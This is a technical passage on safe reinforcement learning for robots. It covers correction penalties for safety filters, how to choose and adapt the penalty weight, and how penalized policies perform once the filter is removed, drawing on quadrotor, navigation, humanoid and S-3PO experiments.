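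*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result for a single penalty on reaching a failure state. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, every optimal controller avoids failure wherever possible and earns the best return a safe controller can earn. Larger penalties keep this property in theory but can make exploration and numerical optimization harder in practice.

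The result does not hold for tasks that allow some risk. In one of the paper's examples, the controller can stay safe for a reward of 0 or take an action that earns 1 but leads to failure. The best policy within the permitted risk takes the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal controller always takes it, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, so the penalty does not favour the 10% policy.

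A correction penalty avoids the delay that makes these thresholds so large, because it applies as soon as the agent proposes the unsafe action. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues similarly note that signals which respond earlier can reduce the failure penalty needed. But to calculate the correction, the designer must already have a filter, or at least a model of the safe actions.

### Comparison with potential-based shaping

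Reinforcement learning has a well-known method for adding rewards without changing the best policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, assign each state a number ψ(x), called its potential, and add

γψ(x′) − ψ(x)

to the reward for each move from x to x′. For example, a designer might give states near a goal a higher potential, so that the agent is rewarded for approaching it.

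In the discounted sum of the extra rewards, the term γψ(x₁) from the first step cancels −γψ(x₁) from the second, and so on, leaving only −ψ(x₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as adding the same constant to every policy's return from a given starting state. In tasks that end, the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions, so designers usually set it to zero.

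A correction penalty cannot be written as potential-based shaping. Two aliased proposals start in the same state and lead to the same next state, so a potential gives them the same extra reward. Shaping therefore cannot make a nearly safe proposal more attractive than a very unsafe one with the same outcome, so it cannot repair a flat critic.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other form of added reward can change the best policy in some task, unless the designer makes further assumptions about the task. One such assumption holds in filtered training, where every unsafe proposal has a safe equivalent with the same next state and task reward, so penalizing the unsafe one does not rule out any outcome. Without the filter, unsafe proposals no longer have these safe equivalents, and the squared penalty moves the best action to (2 + w)/(1 + w).

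Potential-based shaping leaves the difference in return between any two policies unchanged, so it preserves the best policy even if the network can represent only some policies or a fixed amount of noise remains. The correction penalty preserves only the best return, and only if the agent can represent a policy that reaches it without corrections.

Researchers have extended potentials to depend on actions as well as states. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must then add the potential back to its learned action values when choosing an action. If a designer used −wd² as the potential, this step would restore the original task values, including the flat region, so the policy would again have no reason to prefer smaller corrections.

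*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes another method, which reduces the added reward to zero by the end of training. For a correction penalty, this would remove the excessive caution that a large weight causes in the Gaussian example. But once w reaches zero, raising the mean always increases the reward slightly, up to a ceiling of −1, so further training would move the proposals deeper into the unsafe region.

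## Choosing the penalty weight

With an ideal filter and no exploration noise, the best policy is the same for every positive weight. Real training involves noise, limited data and an imperfect critic, so the weight affects how fast the policy learns, how much return it gives up and how much it still relies on the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured these effects in their quadrotor study at four weights, the largest a thousand times the smallest.

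### The quadrotor study

The task was to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone with four rotors, once around a three-dimensional figure eight in 5 seconds. The policy set the thrust of each rotor 50 times per second, so a flight had 250 steps. The reward for each step was exp(−2‖p − p_ref‖²), where p is the drone's position and p_ref is the point it should have reached. This equals 1 at p_ref, 0.61 half a metre away and 0.14 one metre away. The maximum return was therefore 250, but a safe policy could not quite reach it because the position limits cut off the outer 5% of the path. The drone also had to respect limits on its velocity, tilt and rotation rate.

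Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used PPO as the learning algorithm and set the predictive filter to plan 20 steps ahead. For each weight, they trained five policies with different random seeds and tested them from 100 starting states that the filter had confirmed as safe.

Training combined the squared correction penalty with filtered actions and safe resets. Safe resets start each episode in a state from which the filter can find a safe plan, because a drone can be within all its limits but moving too fast to stay within them.

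The table shows task returns, which exclude the penalty and so can be compared across weights. The last row measures how jerky the control was. It is the square root of the summed squares of the changes between successive actions, each divided by the length of a time step.

| | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with the filter | 212.6 ± 13.8 | 214.1 ± 14.0 | 210.7 ± 14.0 | 202.4 ± 13.4 |
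| Return without the filter | 11.2 ± 15.7 | 31.2 ± 44.8 | 210.7 ± 50.0 | 202.3 ± 19.1 |
| Input rate of change | 9.4 ± 2.9 | 7.5 ± 3.3 | 3.8 ± 3.0 | 3.0 ± 3.1 |

Raising w from 1 to 10 increases the return without the filter from 31 to 211 and lowers the return with the filter by only 1.6%. It also halves the input rate of change. Training converged fastest with w = 10 out of the four weights, so in this task the designer did not have to choose between fast learning and a policy that can fly without the filter. Raising the weight to 100 lowers the return with the filter by another 8 points and does not improve the average return without it.

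A rough calculation suggests why small weights had so little effect. The paper does not report the size of the corrections, but if a policy needed a correction of length 0.1 at every step, the penalty over 250 steps would add up to 2.5 at w = 1, 25 at w = 10 and 250 at w = 100. Returns varied by about 14 from flight to flight, so PPO would have difficulty detecting a difference of 2.5, while a penalty of 250 would outweigh the reward for the whole task.

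The figures after ± combine variation between seeds and starting states. They are much larger than the differences in filtered return between w = 0.1, 1 and 10, so those three weights are effectively tied. The jump in unfiltered return is far too large to be chance, but the spread of 50 at w = 10 means the good average may hide a few complete failures. For example, if each unfiltered flight either earned 222 or failed with 11, a failure rate of 5% would give an average of 211 and a spread of 46. Without the filter, policies trained at every weight violated constraints, though less often at higher weights. With the filter on, there were no violations in the final tests.

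### What the penalty adds on its own

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared these policies with standard PPO, which trained without a filter and received a constant penalty for each step that violated a constraint. The policy with w = 10 reached 80% of its final return seven times as fast as the fastest standard version, which also needed 1.8 times as many steps to pass a return of 200. These speed-ups come from filtering, safe resets and the penalty together.

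The extended abstract *Improving Safety Filter Integration for Enhanced Reinforcement Learning in Robotics*, by Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, lists the results for every combination of the three measures at w = 1. The next table rearranges them to show what changes when the penalty is added. Each cell gives the value without the penalty and then with it. The filter was on in all the final tests.

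| Other measures in training | Return | Input rate of change | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200.2 → 210.0 | 16.4 → 6.6 | 82.8% → 71.6% |
| Safe resets | 213.3 → 210.9 | 23.4 → 6.1 | 73.3% → 67.4% |
| Filtered actions | 206.1 → 208.6 | 9.5 → 11.1 | 8.3% → 8.4% |
| Both | 211.3 → 214.1 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 0.23% → 0.22% |

The penalty helped most when training used neither filtering nor safe resets. In filtered training, it raised the return by only 2.5 to 2.8 points, or a little over 1%, well within the spread of 13 to 15, and had no visible effect on violations. Filtering removed most violations, and safe resets removed most of the rest, because a filter cannot keep a drone safe if it starts in a state with no safe way out. The few remaining violations occurred because the filter treated the state limits as soft constraints so that it could always find a solution.

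Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues say that safe resets significantly improve convergence. It is less clear how the penalty itself affects learning speed, especially as the comparison covers only w = 1. The evidence that the penalty reduces the policy's reliance on the filter is much stronger. Only w changed in the test of four weights, so the rise in unfiltered return from 11 to 211 must come from the penalty.

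In the same data, standard PPO took 2.3 milliseconds per training step. Adding only the penalty raised this to 9.8 milliseconds, because the program has to run the filter to calculate the size of the correction. The penalty added no measurable time when the filter was already running. With filtering and safe resets, a step took 11.7 milliseconds without the penalty and 11.6 with it.

The extra computing time per step offsets part of the gain in learning speed. At w = 10, a step took 13.5 milliseconds, five times as long as in the fastest-converging standard version. The sevenfold saving in steps therefore shrinks to a 1.4-fold saving in computing time, and passing a return of 200 takes about 2.8 times as much computing time as in the standard version. When training on a physical drone at 50 steps per second, the number of steps matters more, because each step lasts 20 milliseconds with either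 version.

### Flights on a real drone

For the hardware tests, the policy commanded two tilt angles 25 times per second and had to fly a flat figure eight twice in 15 seconds. The maximum return was 375. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained the policies in a more detailed simulator that included the drone's internal software. They added noise and randomly varied the simulated dynamics to prepare the policies for differences between the simulator and the real drone. They tested each of the three weights in five flights, all with the filter on.

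| | w = 0.1 | w = 1 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 305.5 ± 0.8 |
| Input rate of change | 234.8 ± 13.0 | 199.9 ± 6.0 | 154.0 ± 8.7 |
| Training steps with a violation | 11.9% ± 10.9 | 6.3% ± 7.5 | 2.7% ± 3.0 |

The hardware results resemble those from simulation. A weight of 1 gives the highest return, and a weight of 10 gives smoother flight but a slightly lower return. This 3.4% drop in return is clearer than in simulation because the spreads are so small, although they don't include variation in starting point, since every flight began at the same place. The table of hardware results does not include unfiltered flights, so the finding about filter reliance is based only on simulation.

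The extra computing time was also much smaller, because the detailed simulator already took up most of each training step. A step took about 16 milliseconds with all three measures and about 14 without them.

### Why weights from different papers cannot be compared directly

Other papers use very different weights. In Kushwaha and Biron's experiments, w = 0.3 rescued all the stalled CartPole runs, while w = 1 left one only partly recovered. Yang and colleagues use a weight of 100 in their navigation task, and Eisele and colleagues subtract the plain distance, which amounts to a weight of 1. In Markgraf and colleagues' experiments, the best weight ranged from 0.1 to 2 depending on the task and method.

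The weight converts corrections into rewards, so its value depends on the units of both. Suppose a designer multiplies all actions by c and all rewards by k. Corrections then become c times as long, and a squared penalty becomes c² times as large. To keep the balance between task and penalty the same, the new weight must be

w′ = kw/c² for the squared distance, and w′ = kw/c for the plain distance.

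On the real drone, tilt angles ranged from −0.25 to 0.25 radians, so normalizing them to the range from −1 to 1 means multiplying by 4. The equivalent weight is then 10/4², or about 0.63, instead of 10. That is roughly twice the 0.3 used by Kushwaha and Biron, who also scale by the half-range, whereas the unconverted weights of 10 and 0.3 differ by a factor of 33.

Rewards need the same treatment. In Yang and colleagues' navigation task, the agent earns 20 per step for heading straight to the goal at full speed, while the quadrotor earns at most 1 per step. If the navigation rewards were divided by 20, the equivalent penalty weight would be 5 instead of 100.

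One way to compare such settings is to calculate the correction length at which the penalty cancels r_max, the highest possible task reward for one step. For a squared penalty with weight w, this length is √(r_max/w).

- **Simulated drone:** the break-even length is 1 at w = 1, 0.32 at w = 10 and 0.1 at w = 100, in the units of the rotor thrusts.
- **Real drone:** it is 1 radian at w = 1, which is longer than any possible correction if the policy stays within the permitted angles. At w = 10 it is 0.32 radians.
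- **CBF-RL navigation:** it is about 0.13 in units of velocity, counting progress towards the goal as the task reward and using the full penalty formula.

The number of actions also affects how large the penalty can get. With the same weight, the penalty used by Eisele and colleagues can reach 2 per step on CartPole, which has one action, and 2√6 (about 4.9) on their simulated walking robot, which has six.

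Even after these scales are matched, different tasks can need different weights. Kushwaha and Biron trained policies without a filter and penalized constraint violations at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their standard penalty. In CartPole balancing, 26% of episodes were unsafe with the smallest penalty, 6% with the standard one and none with the largest. But the largest penalty reduced the return for 3D quadrotor tracking from 192 to 75.

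The weight of a correction penalty may matter less when the filter is on, since the policy does not need the penalty to stay safe. In the study by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, raising w from 1 to 100 reduced the filtered return by only 5.5%. This is not a direct comparison, however, because the algorithms and tasks differ.

### A tuning procedure

The following procedure puts these findings into practice. It assumes filtered training and a simulator in which the policy can safely fail.

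1. **Normalize the actions.** Scale each action to run from −1 to 1 before the filter measures any distances.
2. **Estimate a first weight.** Run some filtered episodes without a penalty and note how much the task reward differs between a good step and a poor one. Then decide how long a correction should be to cost that much. If the reward difference is R and the chosen length is d₀, the first weight for a squared penalty is R/d₀². With R = 0.5 and d₀ = 0.5, a quarter of an action's range, this gives w = 2.
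3. **Sweep by factors of ten.** Train with a tenth of the first weight, the weight itself and ten times the weight, using several seeds for each. If the best result is at either end, extend the sweep in that direction.
4. **Test each policy with and without the filter.** Switch off exploration noise and use the same starting states for every weight. Record both returns, the correction rate (the share of steps on which the filter intervenes), the mean length of the corrections and the number of training steps needed to reach a target return.
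5. **Choose according to how the policy will run.** If the filter will stay on, decide how much filtered return to give up for less reliance on it, such as 2% of the best result, and take the largest weight within that limit. If the policy may have to run alone, take the smallest weight at which the two returns agree and unfiltered violations are acceptably rare.
6. **Repeat the chosen setting with new seeds.** The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it really is.

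Kushwaha and Biron used a calculation like step 2 to set the violation penalties in their navigation tasks. They chose weights of 1 and 10 so that the penalty for a violating step offset six to ten steps of reward.

In step 4, the target return should be the same number for every weight. In the quadrotor study, 80% of the final return is 171 at w = 1 but 162 at w = 100, so a target set as a percentage of final return makes the weaker policy seem to learn faster. The results for individual seeds are also worth keeping, because an average can hide a run that never learned.

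For a simulated quadrotor that keeps its filter, applying step 5 with a 2% limit would give w = 10, which loses 1.6%, rather than w = 100, which loses 5.5%. Without the filter, w = 10 is again the first weight at which the returns agree, but the spread is large and some violations remain, so the quadrotor would need further tests before anyone flew it without a filter.

### Signs that the weight is too small or too large

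When the penalty weight is too small, the policy performs well with the filter but poorly without it. Corrections stay large throughout training, and the actions are often jerky because the policy keeps proposing actions that the filter has to change. In the worst case, the critic's value estimates stay flat and the policy does not learn the task.

A high correction rate does not always call for a larger weight. If the mean correction is tiny, the squared penalty is probably too weak near the boundary, and penalizing the unsquared distance may work better. The rate may also be high because the designer measured it with exploration noise, which can push even a good policy over the boundary.

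When the weight is too large, the filter rarely intervenes, but the task return is low both with and without the filter. The policy may stay farther from the constraints than necessary, especially if it trained with a lot of noise, or avoid useful parts of the environment. Early in training, the penalty may fall quickly while the task return hardly rises. Repeating the run with less noise helps identify the cause. If the return recovers, the policy was leaving a margin for its own random errors.

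*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) reports a similar trade-off on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. The agent received a penalty when a safety rule handed control to a backup policy. With larger penalties, the agent learned safe behaviour sooner and was safer at deployment, but its return was lower. An agent can therefore learn the constraints faster without learning the task faster, which is a reason to track corrections and task return separately.

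### Adapting the weight during training

Instead of fixing w, the designer can set a limit on corrections and let the training program find the weight. Let m be the mean correction penalty per step before weighting, measured over recent episodes, and let ε be the highest acceptable value. After each batch of episodes, the program updates

w ← max(0, w + η(m − ε)),

where η sets the size of the change. The weight rises while corrections exceed the limit and falls when they are below it. In optimization theory, w is then a Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking a constraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as often the most practical way to train policies under constraints.

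In the earlier one-step task with the limit u ≤ 1 and noise level σ = 0.2, for example, the best policy for each weight has a mean squared correction of 0.069 at w = 1, 0.020 at w = 7.3 and 0.0019 at w = 100. If the designer sets ε = 0.02 and η = 20 and starts from w = 1, the first update adds 20 × (0.069 − 0.02), or about 1, to the weight. If the policy has time to adjust between updates, the weight keeps rising and settles near 7.3. The designer still has to choose the limit ε, but it is easier to interpret than a weight and does not depend on the scale of the rewards.

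#### Limits on the weight

This rule causes a cycle in filtered training. Without noise, the best policy needs no corrections, so it stays below any positive limit ε. The rule then lowers w towards zero, which makes the critic flat again and lets the policy drift into the unsafe region until corrections exceed ε. A minimum weight above zero prevents this cycle.

Setting ε to zero does not solve the problem, because m is never negative and the weight could then only rise. Exploration noise would keep pushing it up. A maximum weight limits this growth. Dividing the whole penalized reward by 1 + w keeps the training signal from growing with the weight and does not change which policy is best at a given w.

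#### The speed of the updates

The weight should change slowly compared with the policy. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the program instead solves for the best multiplier while holding the policy fixed, the multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the average cost passes the limit, even if the cost estimates are exact. A common smoothing method keeps the multiplier at zero until a violation occurs, so it can react late when cost estimates lag behind the policy. The paper proposes a smooth alternative that can start to respond before the cost reaches the limit.

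Other methods borrow from control engineering. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a PI controller to adjust how strongly the agent avoids actions whose cost its learned model cannot predict well. The controller responds to both the current gap between cost and limit and the accumulated past gap. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds a disturbance estimate to the multiplier's update so that the multiplier reacts faster. It also warns that large multipliers can destabilize learning. These methods all control the cost of constraint violations, but the same update rules work with the mean correction as the cost.

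When the penalty weight w changes, a single critic needs time to adjust because the new weight changes all the values it has learned. This delay occurs even if an off-policy algorithm applies the current w to its stored data, as Kushwaha and Biron do. A separate penalty critic trained on unweighted corrections avoids the delay, because the policy update multiplies that critic's slope by the current w, so a new weight takes effect at once.

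#### What an average can hide

Meeting a limit on the mean reveals little about rare events. Kushwaha and Biron trained one of their comparison methods with a multiplier that allowed violations on 1% of steps. On CartPole tracking, the trained policies violated constraints on 0.3% of steps, but 9.6% of episodes contained a violation of a constraint that the filter would have enforced. A small mean correction can likewise result from a few large corrections. Recording the largest corrections, or the 99th percentile, shows them.

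#### Fixed schedules

A schedule changes the weight according to the number of training steps, without measuring corrections. It could start with a small positive weight. The stalled CartPole runs are a reason to start above zero, and the corridor example in the previous section is a reason to start low, since a heavy penalty can drive a policy that is still unskilled away from a region it could later learn to handle. The schedule could then raise the weight as the policy improves and reduce exploration noise at the same time, so that the larger weight does not produce an unnecessary margin. Holding the weight constant for the last part of training lets the critic settle before the final tests.

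## How penalized policies behave with the filter switched off

In the simulated quadrotor study, a larger penalty weight greatly improved the return of policies run without the filter, but these policies still violated constraints at every weight. A policy that rarely needs correction may still fail without the filter, and only tests with the filter switched off can show whether it does.

### Why removal is a hard test

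During filtered training, the policy only visits states that the filter allows. Without the filter, a single unsafe action can take the system into a state that never occurred in training. The policy then has to extrapolate, and its next action may be worse.

How much harm a slip does depends on whether others follow. For the robot near a wall, let h be the distance to the wall, αh the highest permitted approach speed and Δt the length of a step. If the policy exceeds the permitted speed by e, the distance after the step is

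h′ = (1 − αΔt)h − eΔt.

The factor 1 − αΔt shrinks the effect of earlier errors at every step. If e never exceeds E, these effects add up to at most E/α, so h never falls below −E/α. With α = 1 per second and E = 0.1 metres per second, the robot overshoots the boundary by at most 10 cm. A designer could allow for this by placing the boundary 10 cm in front of the wall.

*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) derives a bound of this kind for groups of robots. It concludes that only a sustained run of large errors takes a robot far past the boundary. At 50 steps per second, for example, one action that is 2 metres per second too fast moves the robot only 4 cm too far. But errors in unfamiliar states tend to come in runs, because a network gives similar actions in neighbouring states. The paper's bound on the probability of a collision therefore requires training data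 that cover the states the robots reach without a filter, but ordinary filtered training supplies no data from beyond the boundary.

A small average correction does not rule out large violations when the filter is off. Suppose one policy always exceeds the permitted speed by 0.1 metres per second. Another exceeds it by 1 metre per second throughout one episode in 100 and needs no corrections in the rest. Both have a mean squared correction of 0.01. Without the filter, the first can overshoot by up to 10 cm in any episode, while the second can overshoot by up to a metre in one episode out of 100.

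### The CBF-RL navigation test

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of removing the filter in a simulated two-dimensional world, where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or walls. The start, goal and obstacles were random, but the agent always started in a safe state. They trained one policy with the filter, one with the correction penalty, one with both and one with neither, then tested them in 1,000 random layouts. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal.

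| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the filter performed equally well with it on but differed by 54 percentage points with it off, so the penalty greatly reduced reliance on the filter. The policy trained with the filter but no penalty did even worse than the one trained with neither, probably because it never hit obstacles during training. The policy trained with neither did hit them, and the task reward subtracted 1 for each collision.

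Training with the filter added little to the success rate once the filter was switched off. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty beat the penalty-only policy by 0.8 percentage points, which is within the sampling error for 1,000 layouts. The gap widened to 4.1 points (91.7% versus 87.6%) when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. The paper reports no spread between training runs, so even this gap may partly reflect one good or bad run. The filter's clearest benefit was during training, when it prevented violations and sped up convergence.

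Removing the filter from the best policy still raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026), a critical review of control barrier functions, found a similar order in its own test of CBF-RL. With 20 obstacles, collision rates were as follows:

| | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 19.4% | 10.8% |
| CBF-RL training | 15.6% | 9.8% |

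Here the filter prevented more collisions than the training did. CBF-RL had less room to improve than in the original test, because the standard policy already succeeded in 80.6% of cases. The review calls the CBF-RL reward "safety-informed" rather than "safety-critical", because it discourages unsafe actions without making them impossible. The filter did not prevent every collision either. The review attributes this partly to constraints that compete when the robot's actions are limited, and partly to errors from applying a continuous-time condition in discrete steps.

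### Tests on a humanoid robot

Yang and colleagues also ran policies without a filter on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The network set the positions of 12 leg joints 50 times per second. In the first test, the robot located obstacles with a depth camera and received velocity commands that would have made it walk into them. It changed its own speed and avoided them.

In the second test, the robot climbed stairs without seeing them, using only measurements of its own joints and movement. It climbed wooden steps 14 cm high, two kinds of concrete stairs outdoors, and steps 30 cm high. A robot running a policy trained without the barrier terms caught its feet on the high steps and stumbled.

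These tests show that a policy trained in simulation can avoid obstacles and climb stairs on a real robot without a runtime filter. Yang and colleagues report no success rates or numbers of attempts, so how often the policy fails is unknown. Even 20 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence. The hardware tests also included no filter-only policy, so they cannot separate the penalty's effect from the training filter's. The rewards for stair climbing also included a penalty for force on the swinging foot and a foot-clearance term that depended on the next stair. It is unclear whether the comparison policy had these terms.

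### Unfiltered results across eight tasks

Kushwaha and Biron tested their SAC policies, trained with a filter and a correction penalty of w = 0.3, on a wider range of systems. The table shows the share of episodes in which a policy violated at least one constraint that the filter was meant to enforce. The first column gives results for plain SAC, trained and tested without a filter or penalty. The last column shows how often the filtered policy worked close to a limit, meaning its executed action satisfied the barrier condition by less than the filter's margin for model error.

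| Task | Plain SAC | Penalized, filter on | Penalized, filter off | Steps near a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 32.4% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 3.2% |
| CartPole, tracking | 58.0% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 18.5% |
| Quadrotor 2D, hovering | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 39.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| Quadrotor 3D, hovering | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
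| Walker | – | 79.7% | 80.0% | 68.7% |
| HalfCheetah | – | 28.0% | 83.6% | 99.0% |

The quadrotor policies were nearly safe without the filter, and the worst one violated a protected constraint in 4.0% of episodes. But plain SAC was also nearly safe on three of the four tasks, so those results provide little evidence about the training method. Two-dimensional tracking is more informative because the share of unsafe episodes fell from 39.2% to 2.1%.

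CartPole balancing showed the opposite. The penalty had fixed the stalled runs, and the filter made few corrections, but with the filter off the policy was almost as unsafe as plain SAC. A penalty weight large enough to restore learning may still be too small to make the policy safe without the filter.

#### Why the tasks differ

The amount of time spent near a limit explains part of the pattern. Walker and HalfCheetah are simulated running robots whose reward rises with speed and whose constraint is a speed limit. The best safe policy therefore runs at the limit almost all the time, and any small excess is a violation. Exceeding the limit can also earn much more reward. On HalfCheetah, plain SAC earned a return of 10,194, compared with 2,710 for the filtered policy. On Walker, removing the filter made no difference because the filter was already failing in most episodes.

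In CartPole balancing, only 3.2% of steps were close to a limit, or about six steps in a 200-step episode. But a single slip makes an episode unsafe. If the unfiltered policy has a 5% chance of slipping at each of those steps, about 28% of episodes become unsafe, which is close to the measured figure. Two-dimensional quadrotor tracking had nearly the same share of steps near a limit, but the same calculation gives a chance of only about 0.4% per step. Time near the limit therefore does not explain the CartPole result, and the CartPole policy handled those steps much worse than the quadrotor policy did. One possible reason is that a tilting pole keeps falling unless the cart catches it, and a single force has to control both the pole's angle and the cart's position.

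#### Comparison with other training methods

Kushwaha and Biron say their PPO agents trained with the filter but do not list the correction penalty among the agents' components. With the filter switched off, these agents were unsafe in 37.0% of two-dimensional tracking episodes, compared with 40.0% for plain PPO. In three-dimensional hovering, they were unsafe in 24.2% of episodes, compared with 10.4% for plain PPO. These results fit the CBF-RL finding that filtered training alone does not teach the constraints, although the difference from SAC may also come from the learning algorithm.

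Training without a filter but with the standard penalty on constraint violations sometimes worked better for policies that had to run alone. It left 6% of CartPole balancing episodes unsafe and only 1.2% of tracking episodes. SAC agents trained this way also kept to the speed limit on both running robots. However, training without the filter led to more violations along the way, with 13.8 per 1,000 steps on two-dimensional quadrotor tracking, compared with 5.7 with the filter.

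The form of the penalty also matters when the filter is off. In another comparison, Kushwaha and Biron trained SAC without the filter but added the squared barrier violation to the policy's loss. These agents were unsafe in 62% of CartPole tracking episodes and 38% of two-dimensional quadrotor tracking episodes, about the same as plain SAC. A squared penalty lets the task reward pull the policy slightly past the limit, as in the one-step task without a filter.

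### Constraining the worst imagined violation

Sun and colleagues designed their method, S-3PO, for policies that will run without the filter. The method uses a safety index φ that is at most zero in safe states. From a safe state, the filter allows an action only if φ is still at most zero after the next step. From an unsafe state, the action must lower φ by at least a fixed amount η or bring it to zero. If an action fails this test, the filter replaces it with the closest one that passes.

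The training program measures each proposed action by the rise in φ that the correction prevents, which Sun and colleagues call the imaginary cost:

Δφ = φ(f(x,u)) − φ(f(x,Φ(x,u))),

where f predicts the next state. S-3PO does not subtract this cost from the reward. It maximizes the task return subject to a constraint on the largest imaginary cost in each episode, which must be at most zero on average over episodes.

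Standard algorithms work with sums, so the program rewrites this maximum as a sum. It keeps a running maximum M and adds only the increase, max(Δφ − M, 0), at each step. If the imaginary costs in an episode are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, the increases are 0.2, 0 and 0.3, which add up to the maximum of 0.5. Using the maximum counts the worst moment of an episode in full, whereas a mean correction would dilute it.

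#### The equivalence lemma

Sun and colleagues prove that, for a given policy and safe starting state, two conditions are equivalent:

- With the filter on, the imaginary cost never exceeds zero.
- With the filter off, φ never exceeds zero.

In a safe state, the filter allows exactly those actions that lead to another safe state. If it never corrects the policy, the same actions therefore keep the system safe with the filter switched off. Conversely, if the unfiltered system stays safe, the filter would have allowed every action. In both cases, the filtered and unfiltered trajectories are identical.

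The proof requires deterministic dynamics and a model that predicts the next state exactly. The underlying filter also assumes a mobile robot that can produce any acceleration and turning rate within its limits, very short time steps, and at most one critical obstacle at a time.

The lemma gives no reason to prefer the imaginary cost over a distance penalty, because both are zero exactly when the filter never acts. They differ only when the filter still makes some corrections, and the lemma does not apply in that case. After the first correction, the filtered and unfiltered trajectories can diverge. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint satisfied only on average does not rule this out.

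#### Results without the filter

The simulated tests of S-3PO used a point-shaped robot, a swimming robot, a four-legged robot and a two-legged robot. Each had to reach goals while avoiding either hazard zones on the ground or solid pillars. The comparison method, filter-only, used the same filter and a similar learning algorithm (TRPO) but no imaginary cost. Each table cell gives the filter-only result followed by the S-3PO result, averaged over two training runs. The cost in the table is the total per episode and measures depth inside a hazard zone or the number of steps in contact with a pillar.

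| Task | Cost without the filter | Return without the filter | Corrections per 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, 1 hazard | 0 → 0 | 2.51 → 2.42 | 27.1 → 2.9 |
| Point, 4 hazards | 0.071 → 0 | 2.50 → 2.39 | 17.8 → 1.2 |
| Point, 8 hazards | 0.087 → 0.171 | 2.59 → 2.42 | 34.3 → 3.4 |
| Point, 1 pillar | 0 → 0 | 2.60 → 2.56 | 31.7 → 0.6 |
| Point, 4 pillars | 0.120 → 0.011 | 2.57 → 2.25 | 20.4 → 1.2 |
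| Point, 8 pillars | 0.691 → 0.015 | 2.62 → 2.03 | 35.2 → 2.3 |
| Swimmer, 1 hazard | 0.260 → 0.031 | 2.58 → 2.60 | 12.4 → 3.8 |
| Four legs, 1 hazard | 0.383 → 0 | 2.65 → 2.20 | 2.8 → 0.01 |
| Two legs, 1 hazard | 0.354 → 0.344 | 2.64 → 2.61 | 3.2 → 3.2 |

S-3PO lowered the unfiltered cost on six tasks, and both methods reached zero on two others. The improvement with eight pillars was large, but the return fell by 22%. On the two-legged robot, S-3PO made almost no difference, and the unfiltered policy had a higher cost than a policy trained with neither a filter nor a constraint (0.240). The filter also did not prevent all violations during that robot's training.

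The correction rate again predicted unfiltered safety poorly. With eight hazards, S-3PO cut corrections by a factor of ten, yet the unfiltered cost doubled. With one hazard, the filter-only policy needed a correction on 27% of training steps but had no violations with the filter off. The filter probably intervened well before the robot reached the hazard, so many of the actions it blocked would have been harmless. With only two training runs per task, the smaller differences could be due to chance.

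Sun and colleagues also compared the imaginary cost with a cost based on the size of the correction, which amounts to imitating the filter. On the task with four hazards, the imaginary cost led to fewer violations. The comparison directly tests their objection to distance, but it covers one task and they present the result only as a graph, so it does not establish how large the advantage is or whether it holds on other robots.

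### An earlier method for training without interventions

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, by Wagener, Boots and Cheng, introduced SAILR in 2021 to train policies for deployment without a filter. SAILR starts with a backup policy that is usually safe from the starting state, such as one that brakes. Before each action, it estimates how much the probability of failure would increase if the agent took that action and then switched to the backup, rather than switching immediately. If the increase exceeds a threshold η, the backup takes over.

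In the data that the agent learns from, the episode ends with a reward of −1 when the filter intervenes. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent receives the penalty and also misses any rewards it could have collected afterwards. An intervention therefore lowers its return substantially, even though the penalty does not depend on the size of the correction.

#### The guarantee

Suppose that the risk estimates are exact, η is zero and the trained policy's return in this modified task is within ε of the best possible. Its probability of failure without interventions is then at most

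(failure probability of the backup policy) + ε.

An intervention lowers the return by at least 1, and the agent always has another action that avoids it. A policy whose return is within ε of the best can therefore trigger an intervention with probability at most ε. In episodes without an intervention, the trajectory is the same with and without the intervention rule. The probabilities are discounted, so late failures count less than early ones.

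This bound is hard to use in practice. With γ = 0.99, the return can be as high as 100. A policy within 1% of that maximum has ε = 1, so the bound on its failure probability is 1, which guarantees nothing. Errors also grow with the time horizon, because the general bound divides both the threshold and the estimation error by 1 − γ. For the same γ, a threshold of 0.001 adds 0.1 to the bound.

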